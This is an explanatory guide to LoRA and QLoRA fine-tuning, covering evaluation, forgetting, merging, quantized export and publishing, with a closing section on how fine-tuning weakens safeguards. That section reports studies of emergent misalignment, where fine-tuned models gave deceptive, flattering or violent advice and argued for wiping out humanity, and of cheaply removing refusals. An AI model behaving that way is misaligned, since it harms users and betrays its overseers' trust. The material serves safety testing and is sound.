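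Suppose the correct answer is that returns close after 30 days, and it has 15 tokens. One model assigns a probability of 0.95 to every correct token except "30", which gets 0.4, while "60" gets 0.6. Its loss is (14 × 0.051 + 0.916) / 15 = 0.11. A second model assigns 0.85 to every correct token, including "30", and has a loss of 0.16. The first model has the lower loss but would state the wrong policy more often than not.

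In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) report a case where similar drops in loss came with different results. At Abacus.AI, they trained adapters for two versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model. One version stores its weights in 16 bits and the other mostly in 8 and 4. The loss on unseen examples fell by almost the same amount in both, 0.00031 and 0.00030. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks done by typing commands, the 16-bit version gained 8.4 points over NVIDIA's published score and the other gained 1.2.

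### A blind comparison

A more direct test is to have people compare the fine-tuned model's answers with the unmodified model's. The unmodified model should have a good prompt that contains the shop's policies, instructions on tone and a few sample replies. Without the policies, its answers would be worse for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. It is better to use questions that customers sent after the shop assembled its data, because the shop already used its 300 held-out conversations to choose a learning rate, and results on them would slightly favor the fine-tuned model.

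Both models answer 300 of these questions. A member of staff sees each pair of answers in random order, without labels, and picks the better one or calls a tie. At 30 seconds a pair, this takes two and a half hours. Suppose the fine-tuned model wins 150 pairs, the prompted model wins 90, and 60 are ties. Without the ties, the fine-tuned model's share is 150/240, or 62.5%. The standard error is:

√(0.625 × 0.375 / 240) = 0.031

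A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from 56% to 69%. The whole interval is above 50%, so the fine-tuned model is very probably better on questions like these. With only 50 questions and the same proportions, there would be 25 wins and 15 losses, and the interval would run from 47.5% to 77.5%, so the shop couldn't rule out that the prompt works just as well.

The staff should count factual errors separately, because a rater may prefer a pleasant answer that is wrong. A language model can also judge the answers if it sees each pair in both orders, but it is worth checking a sample by hand because GPT-4 agreed poorly with people in the Guanaco tests.

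The confidence interval covers random variation in the choice of questions but not in training. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two training methods on Spider, which tests how well a model turns questions into database queries. In single runs, one method was 2.0 points ahead. After seven runs of each, the other was ahead by 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −0.55 to 1.55. Seven runs of one method with identical settings differed by up to 3.8 points. A run costs well under a dollar, so the shop can afford to train two or three times before it trusts a small gain.

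### What the model may have forgotten

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the new examples don't use, which researchers call forgetting. The shop can detect this by running a few public benchmarks on the model with and without the adapter. Unsloth has had a command for this, `unsloth eval`, since October 2026, according to Releasebot's *Unsloth Release Notes* (2026). Both runs should use the same 4-bit base weights, or the shop will mistake damage from quantization for damage from fine-tuning.

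Published scores are a poor substitute for running the base model yourself. NVIDIA reports 60.7% for Nemotron-3.5 on Terminal-Bench, but Sandha and colleagues got 63.3% for the same model with their own setup, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. Their gain is 8.4 points over NVIDIA's score but only 5.8 points over their own baseline, or about five more tasks out of 89.

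Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early study of forgetting with LoRA, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama 2 7B on programming or mathematics, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA at rank 16, 64 or 256. They measured forgetting as the average score on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, which test common sense and school science.

On programming questions and answers, full fine-tuning lowered that average to 41.4%, while LoRA at rank 64 kept it at 50.9%. But LoRA at rank 64 also learned less, solving 41.7% of the programming problems after four passes, compared with 49.8% at rank 256 and a best of 49.7% for full fine-tuning. In mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning, with averages of 56.7% for LoRA and 55.9% for full fine-tuning after 16 passes. Forgetting generally grew with rank and with longer training.

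The programming data had 73 million tokens, and some of these runs repeated it 16 times, whereas the shop trains on 3 million tokens in all. The shop should therefore expect less forgetting, although its two passes could still cause some. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* leaves open whether LoRA forgets less only because it learns less.

### Intruder dimensions

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) compared how the two methods changed the weight matrices of models that had learned a task equally well. A matrix is a sum of components, each of which detects one pattern in the input, produces one pattern in the output and has a strength, called its singular value. The strongest components contribute most of the matrix's output.

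Full fine-tuning only slightly changed the direction and strength of the strongest components. LoRA added strong components in directions unlike any in the original matrix, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. They compared each of the ten strongest components after training with every original component, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a component as an intruder if its similarity to even the closest original component fell below a threshold. In Llama 2 7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to 256 but not in a mathematics model at rank 2,048.

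They then tested the effect of the intruders by reducing the top one in each matrix to 30% of its strength, in a mathematics model trained at rank 256. Accuracy on the new task fell by 0.1%, and the forgetting caused by fine-tuning shrank by a third. Weakening original components of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that the intruders cause some of the forgetting and that the new skill hardly depends on their full strength.

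LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most comparisons, even when both were equally accurate on the new task. But at high learning rates, LoRA produced many intruders and forgot more. It also forgot more when alpha stayed at 8 for every rank than when alpha was twice the rank, as in the running example. Neither problem was visible in test accuracy.

Repeated merging was worse. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small older model, on six tasks in a row and merged each adapter before training the next. The model lost earlier skills faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks, as each task added its own intruder dimensions. If the shop changes its policies every season, it should train a new adapter from the original base weights each time.

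This is consistent with the finding from Thinking Machines that LoRA and full fine-tuning reach equal loss. That loss measures how well a model predicts text like its training data, so two models with equal loss can still differ on other text. For example, suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in all the training data. Then w₂ has no effect on the loss, but it changes the output whenever x₂ isn't zero. Similarly, a few thousand conversations about lamps don't determine how a model with 8 billion parameters should answer a chemistry question, so its answer depends partly on the training method.

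It is harder to explain why Biderman and colleagues' rank-64 adapter fell behind on programming. By the earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold about 320 million bits, over four times what one pass through the data contains. Either that estimate is too high for code or something other than capacity slowed the adapter's learning.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reduces forgetting during training by penalizing changes to the weights that the model's earlier abilities depend on, which it estimates from sample data. This kept about 4 percentage points of earlier performance that ordinary LoRA lost. A stronger penalty preserved more but made the model learn less, or more slowly. For the shop, a lower learning rate or a single pass over the training data is a simpler first thing to try.

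### Keeping the adapter separate, swapping it or merging it

The program that runs the model can load a finished adapter beside the base weights and add its output in every layer, as in training. It can also hold several adapters and choose one for each request. Thinking Machines points out that server programs such as vLLM and SGLang can answer requests for different adapters in the same batch. A hundred adapters like the shop's would take up 8.4 GB, while a hundred merged 16-bit models would take up 1.6 TB.

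The third way is to merge the adapter by computing W + (α/r)BA once for every matrix and saving the result as an ordinary model. A merged model runs in any program that supports the base model and avoids the adapter's extra computation. In a single test by Li and colleagues, keeping the adapter separate slowed prompt reading by 5.6% and answer writing by 24%.

Keeping the adapter separate is safer for the running example because it preserves the arrangement used in training, but it can still go wrong. Sandha and colleagues found that vLLM had skipped 80 of the 232 matrices that one of their adapters covered, without an error message. In a smaller model, rounding in the 16-bit arithmetic left an adapter with only 40% to 50% of its intended effect. Their adapters made unusually small changes, so rounding would probably weaken the shop's adapter less, but a skipped matrix would affect any adapter.

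### Why a merged adapter fits imperfectly

QLoRA trains the adapter on W̃, the rounded copy of the base weights, and the adapter learns to compensate for some of the rounding. If the shop merges the adapter into W, the 16-bit original, the merge removes the rounding errors but keeps the adapter's corrections for them. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.025 became 0.0270 in 4 bits. If the adapter adds 0.001, that weight was 0.0280 during training but is 0.0260 after the merge.

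One way around this is to expand the 4-bit weights to 16 bits and merge the adapter into those. The merged model is then almost exactly the one that training produced, including the original rounding errors. Axolotl's *QLoRA with torchao* describes Axolotl's standard merging program as simulating the NF4 quantization of bitsandbytes, so the program appears to take this approach. Li and colleagues didn't test either way of merging an NF4-trained adapter into 16-bit weights, so the shop has to compare them on its own questions.

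Rounding the merged weights to 4 bits again can do much more damage. In the example block, the merged weight of 0.0280 falls between the levels 0.0270 and 0.0353. It is closer to 0.0270, so the program stores the old code and the adapter's change is lost. To reach the next level up, the adapter would have to add more than 0.0041, or 15% of the weight.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on Llama 3.1 8B in NVIDIA's NVFP4 format. They trained an adapter on the 4-bit model, merged it and rounded the result to the nearest NVFP4 values. Banking77 and CLINC150 ask the model to identify what a customer wants, and AG News asks for the topic of a news story. The scores are percentages:

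| Test | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, not merged | Merged and rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 49.2 | 93.0 | 55.6 |
| CLINC150 | 60.1 | 97.7 | 68.4 |
| AG News | 76.3 | 93.7 | 80.4 |
| Spider | 62.4 | 70.4 | 60.7 |

The merge erased most of what the model had learned during fine-tuning, and all of it on Spider. More accurate rounding doesn't help, because the original weights are already exact 4-bit values, so after a small change their most accurate 4-bit version is usually still the original. This was true of 99.4% of the 140,000 blocks that Li and colleagues checked. GPTQ, a method that uses sample text to correct for rounding errors as it goes, did much better and kept 94% of the gain on Banking77. Two much larger models in another 4-bit format, MXFP4, lost at most 3.6 points.

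The usual way to get a small file is to merge the adapter into 16-bit weights and then quantize the result. Li and colleagues expect the same loss with this method but didn't measure it, and their explanation only partly applies. Because 16-bit weights can lie anywhere between the 4-bit levels, a small change pushes some of them past a midpoint, and they round to a different level. Part of the update therefore survives on average, with added noise. Small updates may still be lost. Sandha and colleagues cite research in which ordinary 4-bit quantization undid training meant to remove knowledge from a model.

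### Training for the merge

Some methods make the merge exact by limiting what the adapter can change. *QA-LoRA* (2023) uses integer formats in which each group of weights shares a scale s and an offset z, so that a weight is s × (code − z). Its adapter adds the same amount c to every weight in a group, and the program can fold that into the offset:

s × (code − z) + c = s × (code − (z − c/s))

The codes stay the same, so nothing needs rounding to 4 bits again. NF4 and NVFP4 have no such offset. For NVFP4 and MXFP4, Scale-QLoRA changes only the block scales and rounds them during training the same way as in the final file.

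Merge-aware training allows a general adapter. At every step, the program adds the adapter to the base weights, rounds the sum to the final format and computes the loss with the rounded weights. Rounding has no useful gradient, since a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the backward pass treats the rounding as if it weren't there. Updates build up in the adapter, and the loss changes only when they push a weight to the next rounding level. In the tests by Li and colleagues, merging after such training lowered scores by at most 0.2 points. But rounding every weight at every step is slow, and on the 8B model each step took 3.9 times as long as with Scale-QLoRA.

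In a control experiment on the 16-bit Nemotron, Sandha and colleagues trained one adapter normally and another with merge-aware training, using the same data, order and learning rate. The updates were so small that even 16-bit rounding erased most of them, leaving about 34% of the size of each adapter's update. On Terminal-Bench, the merged ordinary adapter scored 63.5%, no better than the base model's 63.3%, while the merge-aware one scored 69.1%. Merge-aware training had trained the part of the update that would survive, rather than preserving more of it. However, the merge-aware run also imitated the rounding in the server's attention step, so the merge wasn't the only difference between the two runs.

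Axolotl added merge-aware LoRA training for NVFP4 in September 2026, two months after it added support for merging adapters for mixture-of-experts models back into NVFP4 files. Merge-aware training makes sense for people who want to run the merged model in NVFP4. The final file must use the same rounding rule as training and should not be quantized again with another tool. Li and colleagues found that differences even among tools that round to the nearest value could lower scores by about a point, and that rounding toward zero destroyed the model.

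### Training on the file that will run

GGUF files run in llama.cpp, an open-source program, and in tools built on it such as Ollama. On December 4, 2026, Unsloth released a version that can train a LoRA adapter directly on a downloaded GGUF file. According to Local Model Watch's *Unsloth v0.1.927-beta公開* (2026), that version also saves the adapter in llama.cpp's format, and the user can load it on top of the same GGUF file in Unsloth's chat window. The adapter then runs on the same rounded weights it was trained on, and the user doesn't need to merge it.

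For now, people who write their own scripts can use the feature only with Gemma 3, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and four other model families, which don't include Llama 3.1. The app can't train on GGUF files on a Mac. *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* describes a separate project that builds LoRA training into llama.cpp and supports graphics chips from most makers, including those in phones.

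The shop can get part of the same benefit by exporting its existing adapter as a GGUF adapter, which Unsloth has supported since July, and loading it alongside a quantized Llama 3.1. The base weights' rounding errors would differ from those in training, but no step would round away the adapter's changes.

### Exporting to a local program

For a single merged file, the steps are:

1. Test the separate adapter in the training software, and save the answers for comparison.
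2. Merge it. In Axolotl, the command is `axolotl merge-lora` followed by the configuration file and the adapter's folder. Liquid AI shows how to run it on the main processor if the card has too little memory, by putting `CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES=""` in front.
3. Convert the merged model to GGUF and quantize it. Axolotl's command for this is `axolotl export`. Unsloth combines merging, conversion and quantization in one line, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives as `model.save_pretrained_gguf("directory", tokenizer, quantization_method = "q4_k_m")`.
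4. Load the file. For Ollama, write a text file named `Modelfile` containing `FROM ./model.gguf` (with the real file name), then run `ollama create lampshop -f Modelfile` and `ollama run lampshop`.
5. Put the questions from step 1 to the exported model, with random sampling turned off in both programs.

These are the file sizes to expect for the running example:

| File | Bits per weight | Size |
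|---|---|---|
| Adapter alone | 16 | 84 MB |
| Merged model | 16 | 16.1 GB |
| GGUF, Q8_0 | 8.5 | 8.5 GB |
| GGUF, Q4_K_M | about 4.9 | 4.9 GB |

Q8_0 uses 8.5 bits per weight because it stores a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights. Q4_K_M keeps some matrices at higher precision, so it averages more than 4 bits per weight. An export can briefly need 40 GB of disk space, because the merged model, a 16-bit GGUF copy and the final file may all exist at once.

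Some faults appear only after export. The local program may apply a different chat template from the one used in training, causing the symptoms described earlier. The export may also use the wrong precision. Llama 3.1 uses bfloat16, and converting to float16, an older 16-bit format that can't represent numbers above 65,504, can cause overflows in some models. The tools also have bugs. In July 2026, Unsloth (2026) fixed GGUF exports of some fine-tuned Qwen models and a Windows error that could interrupt the final write.

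To locate a fault, the shop can test the separate adapter, the merged 16-bit model, the 8-bit GGUF and the 4-bit GGUF in turn. If the answers get worse at the merge, the adapter doesn't fit the weights it was merged into. If they get worse only at 4 bits, the 8-bit file solves the problem but is 3.6 GB larger. If every GGUF file fails in the same way, the template is the first thing to check.

### Publishing an adapter

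An adapter is useless without its base model, and it may load without complaint on a slightly different version and give worse answers. Its description should therefore name the exact base model and revision, and the 4-bit format used in training. It should also include:

- the rank, alpha and adapted matrices, ideally with the whole configuration file and the software versions
- the chat template and any system message used in training
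- where the data came from, what license covers it, and whether a model wrote it
- test results for the base model and the fine-tuned one under the same conditions, with the number of questions and runs
- whether those results are for the separate adapter, the merged model or the quantized file
- the intended use, known errors, any loss of general ability and the results of safety tests
- the license of the base model

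Sandha and colleagues list the number of runs behind each benchmark score. Every tensor they didn't train is byte-for-byte identical to NVIDIA's, so anyone can compare the two releases and see exactly which weights changed.

Uploading takes one command, `hf upload`, after logging in to Hugging Face. Axolotl can also upload automatically during training if the configuration file contains a `hub_model_id`. The shop should leave that line out until it has checked the adapter for customers' private details.

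## What fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards and wider behavior

The lamp shop's 3,000 conversations contain nothing about weapons, fraud or self-harm, but training on them can still change how the model answers questions about those subjects. The developer's post-training created the model's safeguards by adjusting the same matrices that the shop's adapter now corrects, rather than a separate part of the model. The loss depends only on replies about lamps, so it doesn't penalize an update that improves those replies but weakens refusals.

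Refusals may be easy to disturb because they depend on a few words. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, cite earlier research showing that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The shop's replies nearly all begin by helping the customer, so training on them may make helpful openings more likely in general. Suppose it lowers the log-odds of refusing (the natural logarithm of the ratio of refusals to answers) by 1 for every request. A 99% refusal rate would then fall to about 97%, while an 80% rate would fall to about 60%. A test that uses only blatantly dangerous requests could miss this shift, because refusal rates change most on borderline requests.

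### Harmless data and weaker refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on public datasets such as Alpaca, then tested them with 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5. Both models gave more harmful answers than before, although the increase was smaller than after training on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, much as they forget skills, or that training for helpfulness might make them less cautious. They also showed that people can deliberately remove a model's safeguards at low cost.

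Results for newer models are less consistent. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) at Canada's National Research Council tested four small models, including the one in the running example. They trained LoRA adapters at ranks 16 and 64 for up to five passes over the training data, then gave each resulting model 1,840 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged as harmful. The figures after training are for the adapter most accurate at its task.

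| Model | Before | After math | After science | After multiple choice | After yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier flagged about 94 of the 1,840 answers before training and between 67 and 143 afterward. Qwen3-4B started out much worse than the other models and improved on three of the four tasks.

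The two highest figures, 48.7% and 35.8%, probably have little to do with safety. Both models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and they began to answer other questions in a similar way. Vishnubhotla and colleagues looked at the answers of a Qwen3-4B adapter and found that Llama Guard had flagged many of these meaningless letters as unsafe.

Harmfulness generally rose during the first and second passes over the training data and then fell, so the shop's two passes would end near its peak. The choice of test questions can also reverse the conclusion. After math training, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

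Other researchers reached different conclusions about similar models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same math dataset made Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B substantially less safe. By contrast, in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on harmless data raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that papers use different layers, learning rates, test questions and judges, which may explain much of the disagreement. For the running example, a change of a few points in either direction seems most likely, but a larger loss is possible.

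### Bad answers to ordinary questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that about 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning roughly that they showed harmful intentions or gave harmful advice. Some suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and others argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

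A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. It also seems to matter whether the example implies that the assistant is deceiving the user.

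The 20% figure depends heavily on the model and the questions. Drake and Eberstadt report about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, but only 4.7% for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterward because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

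Emergent misalignment is different from a loss of refusals. Rao and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which gave harmful answers to innocent questions but showed no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests. A user who tests only refusals could therefore miss it.

Edward Turner and colleagues followed up in 2025 with smaller models, using bad medical, financial and sports advice instead of code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their results. The effect appeared in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters and with a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix. Models with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers were coherent. In the running example, a rank-1 adapter on one feed-forward matrix would have 18,432 parameters, compared with 42 million in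 the shop's adapter.

A small adapter thus gives no protection, and in one case it made matters worse. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code at several ranks. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning on the same data. They suggest that a small adapter has too little room to learn the coding flaw by itself and instead strengthens the model's existing general tendency toward bad behavior. The pattern didn't hold for smaller models, where the rate stayed at about 2% or less at every rank. The pattern also depended on the data, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, compared with 1% for good advice.

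### Why narrow training spreads

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining. Web text includes the speech of many villains, cheats and cynics. If the fine-tuning data consist of bad medical advice, making the model more like such a character raises the probability of that advice and lowers the loss. The model then also takes on the character's other behavior.

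Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's intermediate results into many features, each of which tends to be active on a recognizable kind of text. One feature, normally active on the words of morally questionable characters, became more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got similar results in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

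Giordani's explanation is that any narrow training erodes the developer's post-training, so the model drifts back toward its less cautious pretrained state. Drake and Eberstadt found that their instruction-tuned models moved back toward that state by similar amounts after training on secure and insecure code. Only the LoRA models trained on insecure code also moved toward the bad character, and only they gave misaligned answers at a notable rate. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned in much the same way, so a loss of refusals can't be the whole cause.

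Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization and that no change of character is needed to explain it. They used the original model's intermediate results to measure how far each of 822 test questions was from the center of the training data. The closer a question was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. The same content caused an average of 52.5% less misalignment when it was written as code than when it was written as advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the original model's response to a question helped predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it.

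These explanations may be partly compatible, since a character could explain what the bad answers have in common, and distance could explain which questions produce them. But misaligned models probably don't all share a single "evil" direction. Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between the directions that insecure code and bad medical advice produced in the same model. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse. Because of the distance result, the shop's test should include questions that resemble its customers' messages, such as whether it is safe to rewire an old lamp.

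### How often it happens

Attempts to replicate the effect have produced very different rates. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, with two runs of each. They scored the models on 240 unfinished sentences and counted a model as misaligned only if it did significantly worse than its control. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard in both runs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed almost no difference. All 12 models became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice, although medical advice also has more in common than code does with test questions about harm and safety.

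Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a broader comparison at ETH Zurich. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. To separate spillover from the trained behavior itself, they left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each kind of behavior, the score is the rise in its rate as a share of the largest possible rise:

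score = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 10% of its answers before training and 28% afterward, the score is 0.18/0.90 = 0.2. These are the averages over all behaviors and datasets:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
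| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

Model size made no clear difference in the tests by Domingues and colleagues, while Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. But Schreiber and Goldstein's result depended mainly on models above 200 billion parameters, which Domingues and colleagues did not test. Capability loss may explain part of Ministral's high score, because its results on ordinary benchmarks fell by almost 7 points. The near-zero score for Qwen3.8-27B may have a technical cause, since most of its layers use an alternative to standard attention that the adapter left unchanged.

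Domingues and colleagues also asked the eight original questions and found that the answers don't always reveal a change in behavior. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to these questions on average, but their discrimination score was 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical results on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behavior.

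The shop's risk of emergent misalignment is probably low, because its data consist of good answers. When Domingues and colleagues trained the same models on good answers to the same prompts, the scores stayed near zero. The danger comes from bad answers, especially in generated data. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Subtly wrong health advice caused misalignment when it made up 25% of the data, while insecure code had to make up 75%. The internal feature for bad characters was already more active when 5% of the data was incorrect. Those answers were deliberately wrong, so a few outdated return policies would probably do less harm, but they are still worth removing.

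### Willingness and ability

Refusals and misaligned answers concern how a model uses its existing abilities, which is a separate matter from giving it new ones. A commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes capability as the upper limit of the threat, with the model's compliance varying below that limit.

The best evidence that the two respond differently to fine-tuning comes from OpenAI. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, the company tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It did not release the resulting models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars.

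Fine-tuning cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. Its ability in biology changed much less than its willingness to answer. Scores on several biology tests rose considerably, but Wallace and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the model no longer refusing the questions. The model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. On OpenAI's internal biology tests, it scored below the company's closed o3 model on all but one, where it was one point ahead.

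Fine-tuning barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Extra training raised its score on professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. Neither version completed any of the longer simulated attacks without hints. Both failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which training on hacking puzzles did little to fix.

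OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the modified model did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in either field. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI acknowledges that the training data were fairly small, that better supporting software might have brought out more ability, and that further pretraining might have added knowledge. It compared the modified gpt-oss with open-weight models that had received no such training, so the comparison overstates the threat from gpt-oss relative to the others. The result also applies only to this model, and removing refusals from a more capable open-weight model would expose more capability.

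Worst-case tests have since become a recommended practice. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls them a necessary step before an open-weight release, because testing the original version alone gives only a lower bound on what a modified version could do.

A model's willingness to answer is easier to change than its skills, perhaps because the change requires less information. A refusal is close to a yes-or-no decision, and the knowledge needed to answer is often already in the weights. A model has to learn a new skill from examples that contain it or from tasks on which it sometimes succeeds. Training the shop's adapter can teach the model a return policy because the conversations contain it, but nothing in them would make the model better at biology.

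### Checking a model before and after

The shop can't predict from published studies whether its adapter will weaken the model's safeguards, but it can measure the change. It should test the unmodified model before training, because a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model isn't evidence that training weakened the safeguards if the original model gives the same answer.

1. Collect four kinds of questions: clearly harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, open-ended questions about the model's opinions and advice, and questions close to the shop's business. XSTest, a public set, has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them. "How do I kill the power to a ceiling light?" would be a good addition.
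2. Put them to the model with and without the adapter, with the same 4-bit base weights, chat template, system message and sampling settings. Ask the open-ended questions several times with random sampling on, since a rare bad answer may not appear the first time. Domingues and colleagues generated ten answers to each.
3. Score harm, refusal and coherence separately. Otherwise a judge may count nonsense as harm, as Llama Guard did, or a model that refuses everything may look safe.
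4. Have a person read every answer that changed from a refusal to a reply, and a sample of the rest. Automatic judges are too unreliable to settle a difference of a few points.

Comparing the answers question by question makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the original model refuses 285 of 300 harmful requests and the fine-tuned one refuses 270. If 20 requests changed from refusal to answer and 5 changed the other way, the net loss is 15 refusals, with a standard error of about √(20 + 5) = 5. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of three standard errors. With 12 changes one way and 7 the other, the net loss would be 5 and the standard error about 4.4, and chance could easily produce a loss that small. Even if none of 300 separate questions gets a misaligned answer, the true rate on such questions could be as high as about 1%.

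If the fine-tuned model does worse, the shop can look for the reason by training a second adapter with the same settings on 3,000 clean conversations from a public dataset. If both adapters weaken refusals equally, the cause is probably the settings or fine-tuning in general. If only the first adapter weakens them, the shop should look for bad examples in its own data.

The simplest remedy is to mix in examples of the behavior the shop wants to keep. The shop could start with 150 conversations, or 5% of the data, in which the original model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones that sound dangerous, and handles general questions. These examples must not overlap with the test questions, and a person should review them. The 5% is a first guess, so the shop should compare adapters trained with and without these examples.

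Experiments suggest that a few good examples can help repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to make their misaligned GPT-4o behave almost normally again. Rao and colleagues at first saw a similar recovery after 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they matched the lengths. The shop's added examples should therefore be about as long as its own replies.

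Some remedies change the training itself, and their effects vary. SafeLoRA compares the weights of a model before and after the developer's post-training to estimate which changes made it safer. It then adjusts any part of the finished adapter that departs too far from those changes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training data | Ordinary LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate version | SafeLoRA, safest version |
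|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 68.5% correct, 6.9% harmful | 67.8% correct, 3.2% harmful | 49.7% correct, 2.5% harmful |
| Science | 74.1% correct, 3.6% harmful | 69.9% correct, 6.7% harmful | 67.7% correct, 3.3% harmful |

On math, the most accurate SafeLoRA version halved the harmful answers with almost no loss of accuracy. On science, it was less accurate than ordinary LoRA and gave more harmful answers. The last column is also slightly too favorable, because it shows the version that scored best on the safety test itself, while the ordinary adapter was the most accurate one.

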